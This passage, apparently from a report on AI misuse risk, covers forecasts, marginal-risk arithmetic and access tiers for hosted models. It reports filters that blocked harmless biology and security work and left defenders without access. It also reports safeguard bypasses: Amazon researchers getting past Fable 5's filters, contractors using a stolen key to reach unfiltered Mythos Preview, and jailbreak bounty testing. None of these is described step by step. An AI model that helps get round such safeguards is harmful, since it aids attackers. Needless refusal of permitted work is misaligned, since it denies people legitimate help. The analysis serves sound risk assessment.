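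The panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the public 35 percent. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters see a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50 percent chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying these figures by the experts' median of 62 percent gives a rough overall chance of 16 percent by 2031 and 31 percent by 2035, or "highly unlikely" and "unlikely" on the British yardstick.

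Quoting these figures as forecasts of misuse would greatly overstate the risk from criminals and hostile states. The forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyber attacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon came in a lower group, with transport accidents.

Forecasts of cybercrime losses will be the quickest to check, because the FBI publishes a total every year. Starting from almost $21 billion in 2025, the median expert expected the following:

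| Year | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Only one column can be tested, because progress up to 2030 will be slow, rapid or something in between. The total also includes crimes that involve no AI, so a result near $70 billion would fit the experts' view that AI favours attackers but wouldn't prove it.

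The panel also considered when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Experts put the chance of this happening at 25 percent by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute didn't count this as a "yes" because the models had already been released. It was right to apply its own rule, since a forecast can't be tested if the question can be reinterpreted afterwards. But for anyone who wanted to know whether governments would soon step in, the directive was more informative than the official answer of "not yet".

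The Belfer Center's October 2026 paper on AI-enabled terrorism ends with nine predictions that it describes as falsifiable. They cover how the first major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack may happen, not how likely one is, so nobody can fully score them until one occurs.

One of the authors, Stephen Casper, explained the thresholds to Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* A major event is a terrorist incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The team took these figures from laws on advanced AI. The financial threshold is a hundredth of the Forecasting Research Institute's, so the two forecasts can't be compared directly. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover, at £1.9 billion, would pass the Belfer threshold for damage and fall far short of the other one. (It wasn't terrorism, and nobody has shown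 that AI caused it.)

Casper expects the harm to be biological, chemical or cyber. But an AI-assisted bombing that seriously injured 60 people would also meet his thresholds, and the evidence from known plots makes a bombing at least as plausible. He also expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. The open-weight part is clear enough to check, but the part about poor safeguards is weaker, because after a mass killing almost everyone would describe the safeguards that failed as poor. The prediction would be much stronger if independent testers had graded each leading model's safeguards beforehand.

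### Changed words, safe phrases and prevented attacks

A carefully worded judgement can change before it reaches the public. In May 2025 the NCSC assessed that AI tools would "almost certainly" improve attackers' ability to exploit known flaws. Its press notice said the tools were "set to" do so, and Tech Monitor reported that they would "likely" do so. On the yardstick, "almost certainly" means a chance of at least 95 percent, while "likely" means 55 to 75 percent. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the assessment, overstated the likelihood by saying that AI "is going to" make attacks more frequent and intense. Agencies could prevent some of this by printing the percentage range next to the word each time.

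"Realistic possibility" causes a different problem. On the yardstick it means a chance of 40 to just under 50 percent, which is alarmingly high for a serious attack, but in ordinary English it can describe anything that isn't absurd. Analysts may choose it when they don't know how likely something is. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) calls AI-enabled coordination its most uncertain pathway to harm, then rates it a "realistic possibility" on all three of its measures, with low confidence. The low confidence rating is honest, but three identical answers near the middle of the scale look more like a lack of information than three separate estimates. A range such as 10 to 60 percent would serve readers better.

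The phrase "realistic possibility" is even less informative when analysts add a second hedge. In January 2024 the NCSC wrote that it was a "realistic possibility" that expertise, money and data "may become less important over time". No outcome could prove this wrong, because it gives a moderate chance that something might happen and sets no date. The British government's guidance warns against using "might" this way, because it implies a judgement without making one.

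Successful warnings are hard to score because they can prevent the event they predict. A week before Russian forces entered Ukraine in 2022, Britain's Defence Intelligence published President Putin's invasion plan. The invasion went ahead, which showed that the warning was sound. If Putin had called it off because of the publicity, the same warning would have looked like a false alarm.

Warnings about AI are meant to help prevent the harm they predict. Casper says his team hopes to help prevent the attack it describes, and the NCSC wants organisations to install updates before they are attacked. If they do, a forecast of widespread damage will turn out wrong because people acted on it.

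Analysts can partly avoid this problem by forecasting attempted attacks as well as successful ones, since a blocked attack still leaves traces in a network's records. They can also say in advance what they expect if nobody acts, then leave decoy computers without the latest updates and count the automated attacks that reach them. This evidence protects forecasters from being judged wrong when their warnings worked. It also protects the public, because without it an agency whose prediction failed could always say that its warning had worked.

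## Estimating the added risk in numbers

Knowing that an attack is likely doesn't tell a developer how much harm one model would add, because the attack may have been just as likely without it. To estimate the difference, analysts extend the simple formula for expected loss from one possible attack to everybody who might attempt one in a year:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × loss per success

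They then work out the formula twice:

marginal risk = expected harm with the model released − expected harm without it

Analysts can observe only one of these two worlds, so every figure for marginal risk depends partly on a world that nobody has seen.

### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a country has fifty fraud gangs like the one profiled earlier, and a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that is good at languages and conversation. Every figure in the table is invented.

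| Situation | Gangs | Attempts per gang | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No useful model is public | 50 | 20,000 | 0.20% | £5,000 | £10.0 million |
| Only an older, near-equal model is public | 55 | 28,500 | 0.24% | £5,000 | £18.8 million |
| The new model is public | 55 | 30,000 | 0.24% | £5,000 | £19.8 million |

If no useful model was public before, the release adds £9.8 million a year in harm. Increases of 10 percent in the number of gangs, 50 percent in attempts and 20 percent in the chance of success multiply to almost double the harm. If the gangs already had the older model, the release adds only about £1 million. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss was a real case of this kind.

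The £1 million estimate depends mostly on how many attempts a gang is assumed to be able to make with the older model. If that model were slow enough to limit the gang to 22,000 attempts a year instead of 28,500, expected harm without the release would fall to £14.5 million, and the release would add £5.3 million. If the older model could support 30,000 attempts, the release would add nothing. The loss per victim matters much less. Cutting it by 23 percent, the same proportion as the cut in attempts, would reduce the estimate only to about £760,000.

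A small error in either of two large totals can greatly change a small difference between them. An assessor should therefore test the older model as thoroughly as the new one, which OpenAI did not do in its study of gpt-oss.

The formula can also mislead if the inputs affect one another. For example, if gangs already use every bank account they can find to move stolen money, they may make 50 percent more attempts but collect hardly any more money.

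### Nine models of cyber attack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) made one of the first systematic attempts to supply the inputs for an assessment of hacking risk. They built nine scenarios, each combining an attacker from one of RAND's five tiers with a target and a method. The scenarios range from an amateur who redirects company invoices to a state service that steals aircraft designs. For simplicity, the researchers counted only economic harm, in dollars.

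They divided each attack into stages taken from the 14 objectives in MITRE ATT&CK, such as getting in, moving between machines and taking data out. They kept only the stages at which a failure would end the attack, and multiplied the chances of success:

chance of success = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stage 2) × …

Because the chances of passing each stage are multiplied together, modest help at every stage can greatly increase the chance that an attack succeeds. With ten stages and an 80 percent chance of passing each, an attack succeeds about 11 percent of the time. If AI raises each chance to 85 percent, the attack succeeds about 20 percent of the time. The calculation treats every stage as a pass or a fail, although a real intruder may get through one stage clumsily and make later stages harder.

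For the baseline, Murray and colleagues estimated each input for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using past cases, police and industry data, and a specialist's review. To connect the inputs to something measurable about AI, they chose two sets of hacking tests, Cybench (competition puzzles) and BountyBench (real software flaws). Experts then estimated what each input would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task from these tests and all the easier ones.

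The researchers collected these estimates through a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, discuss their reasons and then answer again. They approached 43 cyber security experts, and nine agreed to take part. For every input and every level of AI ability, each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two limits. Each expert had to give 50 such sets of figures for a single scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human specialist checked for implausible answers.

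A Monte Carlo simulation carried the uncertainty through to the final figure by repeating the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. On each run, the computer selected one expert, drew a value from each of that expert's ranges and calculated the annual harm. Drawing all the values from the same expert prevented a pessimist's estimates from being offset by an optimist's within a run. The result is a range of possible losses, some more probable than others.

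### What the nine models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than with no AI, and higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve all the test tasks. With the 2025 AI, expected harm rose by the largest percentage in the scenario of an amateur committing invoice fraud, but across all the scenarios neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more.

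No single input explained the increases. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it raised the chance of success or the damage. An assessor who tests only whether a model makes an attack more likely to succeed could therefore miss much of the added harm. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause, although it is in the invented fraud example. The simulated experts thought more attempts would attract the police and need infrastructure that attackers lacked.

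The estimated sizes of the increases are not very reliable. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, some of the human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The simulated experts supplied all the figures for the other eight scenarios. Expected harm fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline, which left out some of its high values. The invoice fraud result is weak for a different reason: this kind of fraud depends on deceiving people, which neither set of tests measures.

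The human experts' average was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results because a few very high estimates pulled it up. Those estimates may be right, but a reader who sees only the average would not know how much it depends on them.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but they reasonably argue that publishing numbers lets experts find the input they disagree on, which is difficult with a phrase such as "significant uplift". Two experts whose estimates of total harm differ tenfold may find that they disagree only about how many new criminals AI would attract, and police could then look for evidence on that.

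Someone deciding whether to release a model would have to adapt the method, because it compares a world where all the attackers in a scenario use AI with one where AI doesn't help them. They would run it once with the test scores of the best model already available and once with those of the new model. The method also leaves out any improvement in defences. It assumes that attackers have full use of the AI, which is fair for a model they can download. For a hosted model, Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the chance that an attacker gets past the guardrails. This factor should apply only to the added harm, since a gang that can't use the model will carry on with its old methods. In the fraud example, guardrails that stopped 70 percent of the gangs from using a hosted model would reduce the added harm from £9.8 million to about £2.9 million.

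### Catastrophes with no track record

The formula works best for crimes that happen often. If nobody has ever attempted an attack, the baseline numbers of actors and attempts are zero, and any percentage increase leaves them at zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that their experts' ranges may not capture rare, enormous losses, which can make up a large part of expected harm.

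The absence of a past catastrophe is of little help in estimating the risk of one. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the expected harm is $1 billion a year when its annual chance is 1 in 1,000, and $100 million a year when it is 1 in 10,000. The probability of ten years without the catastrophe is 99.0 percent in the first case and 99.9 percent in the second, so a decade without one barely helps to tell the two cases apart.

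*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that advanced AI adds a difficulty, because analysts can't give a probability to an event nobody has imagined. It also warns against the "Lucretius problem", the habit of treating the worst event on record as the worst that could happen.

Their proposal builds on an exercise that American insurers already carry out under a law on terrorism insurance. The insurers receive a detailed story about an attack that never took place, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material across part of Atlanta. The story gives the street corner, the hour and the direction of the wind, and each insurer estimates what it would have to pay. Carpenter and colleagues want permanent teams to write similar stories about AI. Insurance underwriters, the people who price risks, would estimate how often each type of event might occur and what it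 would cost. An agency would add the results to the estimates for events that have already happened, publish the total and order the next story:

estimated harm = (frequency × average loss) for observed events + (frequency × average loss) for imagined events

In an invented example, known types of attack happen twice a year and cost £50 million each, so the expected loss is £100 million a year. The underwriters think an imagined attack costing £20 billion has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year, which adds £40 million. If their estimates of that chance range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the total could be anywhere from £102 million to £300 million. An analyst who ignored the imagined attack would report £100 million and appear much more certain.

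Carpenter and colleagues insist that the writers and the underwriters be different people. A frightening story can make an event seem probable, and an underwriter who didn't help write it is freer to judge the event nearly impossible. The process could therefore correct exaggerated fears as well as complacency. A good story also includes a point where someone could have prevented the disaster, which shows the authorities where to act.

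The Atlanta exercise is only a partial precedent because insurers mainly estimate losses in it, and with AI the frequency of attacks is at least as hard to estimate. A detailed story is also hard to assign a probability to, because the chance of a bomb at that corner at that hour is practically zero. Underwriters have to decide which wider class of attacks the story represents, and two underwriters may choose very different classes.

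Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that an analyst who ignores imagined events will underestimate the risk. The proof assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, which nobody can check until catastrophes occur. Their model also treats events as independent, although a new method of attack often leads to several attacks in a row. They concede that writers may favour dramatic plots and that malicious people could learn from the stories. Dark speculation is therefore more convincing as a way to find neglected dangers than to measure them.

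### The dispute over marginal risk

Basing decisions on marginal risk stops people from blaming one model for dangers that existed before it. In the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio considered marginal risk important for keeping restrictions in proportion to the risk. If decisions ignored marginal risk, a developer could face demands to withhold a model that only repeats what criminals can already download.

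Small increases in risk can add up unnoticed when each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Bengio compared this to the story of the frog that doesn't notice the water getting hotter. In the fraud example, suppose a rule blocks any release that adds more than £1 million of harm a year. It would block a single model that added £9.8 million but allow ten successive models that added £980,000 each, although the victims would lose just as much in the end.

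Competition makes this worse. If two companies have near-equal unpublished models, the first to publish adds £9.8 million and the second adds very little, so each has a reason to argue that its rival was about to publish anyway. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds marginal risk sensible in general, but notes that some companies' policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Similarly, City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that Anthropic has changed its own policy and will no longer halt development of a potentially dangerous model if a competitor has already released a similar one.

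Defenders of such rules can reply that holding back alone achieves little once a rival's model is public. This is true if people have already downloaded the model, but less convincing if the rival hosts it and could still restrict it.

The estimated added risk of an open-weight model also depends on which model it is compared with. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models and lighter measures for those well below them. The framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, whose own open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones. An actor who needs a private copy cannot use a closed model instead, so the right comparison is with the best model already available to download. A release could be well below the best closed models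 and still add a great deal to what that actor can do.

The main alternative to measuring marginal risk is a fixed baseline. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers as choosing between the two, and gives the 2021 tools in OpenAI's framework as an example of a fixed baseline. A fixed baseline accounts for accumulated harm. But almost every new model will eventually look dangerous compared with the tools of 2021, even if it adds nothing to what is already public and withholding it would protect nobody.

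Assessors can avoid much of the dispute by reporting both figures. In the fraud example, they would report that the new model adds £1 million to the harm possible with the older one, and that the two models together add £9.8 million to the harm possible with neither. They can use the smaller figure to help decide about this release and the larger one to judge whether the country needs better defences or stricter rules for all developers. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend that developers periodically review whether the accumulated trend should change their threshold for release.

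Numerical limits would make such a review harder to avoid. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. But current estimates are too uncertain to support a precise limit, since changing one assumption about the older model moved the fraud estimate from zero to £5.3 million. A limit on total harm would also require someone to add it up across companies.

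## Deciding who may use a hosted model

A developer with only a rough estimate of added risk still has to decide what to do with a finished model. A developer that hosts the model can give different users different access, and can reverse the decision later. For example, it may give one group of customers the full model and the public a version that won't help with certain subjects.

### From no release to general release

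| Option | Findings that favour it | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Tests can't rule out severe harm, and nobody has shown that the guardrails would hold | OpenAI held back its Astra model in August |
| Selected partners | The model adds a lot to what attackers can do, but defenders could use a head start | Claude Mythos Preview, April |
| Trusted access, open to applicants who pass vetting | Honest and malicious users make the same requests, but checks on who they are can separate many of them | OpenAI's Daybreak programme |
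| General release with some subjects blocked | The danger lies in a few subjects, and the filters on them withstand attack | Claude Fable 5, June |
| General release with ordinary guardrails | Equally capable models are already public, so the marginal risk is small | Models well behind the frontier |

Vetting works better against some actors than others. It will probably stop a lone novice, who has no employer to vouch for him. A fraud gang might steal an approved customer's account. A state service could recruit one of that customer's employees, or work through a genuine research institute whose requests look like ordinary science. Assessors should therefore trust vetting less when their main worry is a state programme than when it is amateurs.

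Developers can also let people benefit from a model without giving them direct access. OpenAI lets approved security companies use its restricted models on behalf of their clients. This gives OpenAI fewer users to vet, but it relies on each company to control its own staff.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In early April 2026, Anthropic began by giving Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. The model's skill at exploiting software flaws was well ahead of the trend. The organisations were to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners.

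On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's software could be catastrophic, and for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic was in effect choosing partners by how much harm an attack on them could cause, which is the consequence part of the risk formula. Because important organisations can still have poor security, new partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

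In the same announcement, on 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need strong and precise safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June it released a model of the same class to the public and called its safeguards "robust enough". Anthropic doesn't explain the change. The two statements are easier to reconcile if the missing quality was precision, because the safeguards released on 9 June blocked a great deal of harmless work.

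### Fable 5 and its weaker substitute

The June release was one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, which had the cyber safeguards lifted, was for Glasswing partners.

Classifiers check Fable 5's conversations for hacking, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. At launch, Anthropic sent any request that triggered a classifier to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. That average doesn't show how much the classifiers affect people such as security engineers, who may trigger one every day even if a novelist never does.

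Outsiders offered rewards for breaking Anthropic's filters spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a whole class of harmful help. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks entirely, and wants to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people using them.

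For that purpose, it began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. Honest customers lose some privacy, but investigators can see attacks spread over many requests.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everybody.

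The Commerce Department imposed the export controls. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that Commerce confirmed lifting them, and the letter lifting them came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Berger (2026), in *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*, instead attributed the controls to the State Department. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

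The US government's order cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's security team took the problem to the White House, according to InfoQ (2026). More broadly, officials feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

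Anthropic argued in its defence that the marginal risk was small. On 12 June it said the method had uncovered a few minor flaws that were already known. Its fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

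If those tests were sound, this use of the method gave attackers almost nothing new. But the government had reason to worry about what else the method might get the model to do, and it couldn't have found that out in a few hours. The order is harder to justify for Mythos 5. Its vetted users, who included the NSA according to Nextgov, already had the cyber safeguards lifted, so a way around Fable 5's filters was no new reason to take Mythos 5 away from them.

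On 26 June the government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time, though it also wrongly blocked more requests during ordinary programming. DW reported that Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks proactively and to tell the government about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, according to Thomas and colleagues.

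OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure. On 26 June it limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who the partners were, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). It said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government certain models up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The order to Anthropic ten days later was compulsory, so other developers had reason to treat requests under the scheme as more than suggestions.

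### Narrowing the biology filter

At first, Anthropic routed almost every biology question sent to Fable 5 to a weaker model. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help a weapons developer. It also cited the American intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which found that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic chose a crude filter because building a precise one first would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months.

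When malicious questions are rare, even an accurate filter blocks mostly innocent ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 10 million biology questions are malicious, and a filter catches 99 percent of those and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. It would block 99 malicious questions and about 100,000 innocent ones, so roughly one blocked question in a thousand would be malicious. A provider can reduce the wrongful blocks by defining more precisely what the filter should block or by finding out who is asking.

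On 7 August Anthropic announced that a retrained classifier had reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 percent in its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), people could now get help with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork, and doctors with more of their clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional biologists still couldn't use Fable 5 for much of their research. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals more permissive safeguards.

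The 85 percent figure measures convenience. To judge safety, an assessor would also need to know how many dangerous requests the old and new filters missed, and Anthropic says only that the new one still "generally" catches them. Safety also depends on the substitute model, because switching to a weaker model reduces the help an attacker gets but doesn't always end it. By August the substitute was Claude Opus 5, the model that drafted the grant application on smallpox's virus family in Anthropic's case reports.

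### OpenAI's tiers and GPT-6 Cyber

In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had "Critical" hacking ability, the top level on the company's own scale, and it delayed the release. Days later it expanded Daybreak, its programme for security workers, into two tiers. The Blue tier removes the filters around OpenAI's general model, and the Red tier gives access to models OpenAI has trained specially for security work.

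The gap between the tiers is much wider than the names suggest. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced hacking requests that each version completed:

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with all its guardrails | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

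Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because the refusals trained into the model remained. Admission to Red therefore needs the strictest vetting. Blue still helps with less sensitive work, such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins.

OpenAI released Astra to the public in September with some of its hacking abilities restricted, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). It had also trained the model to refuse more often when a user has been flagged as a possible risk, according to OpenAI's safety overview. Under this form of vetting, everybody starts with ordinary access and suspicious users lose some of it.

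GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. It is a version of Astra tuned for security, and OpenAI rated it Critical. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the model wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only some existing Daybreak Red customers got access.

| | Mythos 5 | GPT-6 Cyber |
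|---|---|---|
| Relation to the public version | The same model as Fable 5, with the cyber filters lifted | A version of Astra with further training in security |
| First users | Organisations whose software would be catastrophic to lose | A select group of approved Daybreak Red customers |
| Main conditions | Security requirements and 30 days of stored traffic | Identity and account checks, with extra monitoring of risky work |

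In both cases the most dangerous version went to customers before outsiders could examine it properly. OpenAI responds in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that defenders have a limited period to prepare, which it calls a "defender's window". That argument is stronger for giving access to a small group that repairs widely used software than to a large one, because each additional customer is another account that could be stolen.

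### The White House accord and the NSA's request

AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September. According to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The government's minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Auditors could check whether a company enforces its own access rules, but it is not yet clear how much the companies will let them see.

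Jay Clayton, who oversees the NSA as Director of National Intelligence, is in charge of the task force. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Any further work was to go to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to Faisal's (2026) summary of the report, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research*. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken modern encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power,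 and intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

The two companies replied in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings. Three days later the NSA disputed the reports of a requested pause, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

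Both accounts of the request rely on unnamed sources, possibly the same ones, so the request is credible but unconfirmed. If it was made, it went further than the June order, because it concerned which of a company's own researchers could ask a question at all, whereas a rule about customers takes effect once a model is ready.

### Contractors without filters

Companies also give access to people who are neither customers nor researchers. Anthropic pays contractors, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons did not run on any of these conversations. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

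The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* takes its figures from a risk report that Anthropic published in August. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the bioweapon filters for those chats, and the logging that would have alerted reviewers. Many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for. The company concluded that before April such an attacker could probably have got a job testing its models.

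Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' side of the conversations for harmful biology. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which contractors were supposed to ask dangerous questions. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clear misuse.

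This is reassuring about the 62 but much less so about the red-teaming transcripts, because posing as a red-teamer was the best disguise available to a real attacker. Staff read 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, or about 8 percent. If ten of the 378 had concealed genuine misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43 percent of the time. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. It also now thinks it more likely that there are other gaps of this kind it hasn't found.

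A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a digital key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without its biology filters, when Anthropic was limiting that model to selected partners. Anthropic cut off this access the same day it received a tip from outside the company.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 did not cover the contractor platforms. Strict vetting of 200 organisations gives little protection if 50,000 people can reach the model another way. An assessment of who can use a model should therefore start with a list of every account that can reach it, including those of staff, contractors, testers, resellers and cloud partners, and record which guardrails run on each.

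### Defenders and researchers left outside

Restrictions also stop people who would have used the model responsibly. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the leading models often refused requests from many security workers. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing after the June expansion were at most 0.1 percent of that number.

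*Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that restricted access favours companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts, while the volunteers who maintain free software wait for other people's discoveries. This slightly exaggerates the exclusion. Daybreak accepts approved individuals, the Linux Foundation was among Glasswing's first partners, and Anthropic promised $4 million to open-source security groups. Fixes to widely used software also protect people who never had the model. But someone has to check each reported flaw and write the fix, and volunteers with no budget may receive far more reports than they can handle.

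Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, said during the June controls that they restricted only the organisations that needed to test their systems. This wasn't quite true at the time, because attackers who had to rely on open-weight models were at a real disadvantage. His argument became much stronger in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is roughly as good as Mythos 5 at hacking. Once attackers can download an equally capable model, restrictions on a hosted one lose most of their value but still hold back defenders who are waiting for approval. Developers should therefore review each restriction whenever a comparable open-weight model appears.

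### Power over access, and secret evidence

A few AI companies now decide who gets the best tools for finding software flaws. Glasswing's launch partners include large security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, but their smaller competitors did not get access. The AI companies also set the terms of use. In October OpenAI told some Daybreak users that it would use their session data to improve its models even if they had opted out. After complaints, it said that they could still opt out of having their work used for training and that it wanted the data only for safety, as Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*.

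Companies can reply that somebody has to choose, and that they know their models best. Giving the choice to officials wouldn't remove the problem of power. The June order cut off the NSA along with everybody else, and it came while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military uses of its models. No public evidence connects the order to the court case, but the government gave no reasons for the order, so outsiders can't easily rule out a connection.

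Most of what the public knows about the Amazon report comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. Anthropic is also the source for the claim that CAISI tested the company's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Outsiders know even less about the models that the administration is said to have rejected, so they can't tell whether those decisions prevented attacks or only delayed useful products.

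Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a working bypass would teach people to use it. That reason weakens once the developer has fixed the problem, and it never justified withholding the general grounds for a decision. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a scale for scoring bypasses on four criteria: how much a bypass lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily people can find it. Officials could publish these scores without describing the method. According to Anthropic, the Amazon bypass would have scored very low on the first criterion, because much weaker models could do the same. The companies drafting the scale have a commercial interest in low scores, so it would be better for a government tester such as CAISI to assign them.

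## Deciding whether to publish a model's weights

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5, and less than three weeks later it brought the model back with a better filter. If the company had published the model's weights, it could not have shut the model down or imposed the new filter, because people would have gone on running their own copies. A developer that publishes weights gives every user access and cannot later withdraw it from anyone who keeps a copy.

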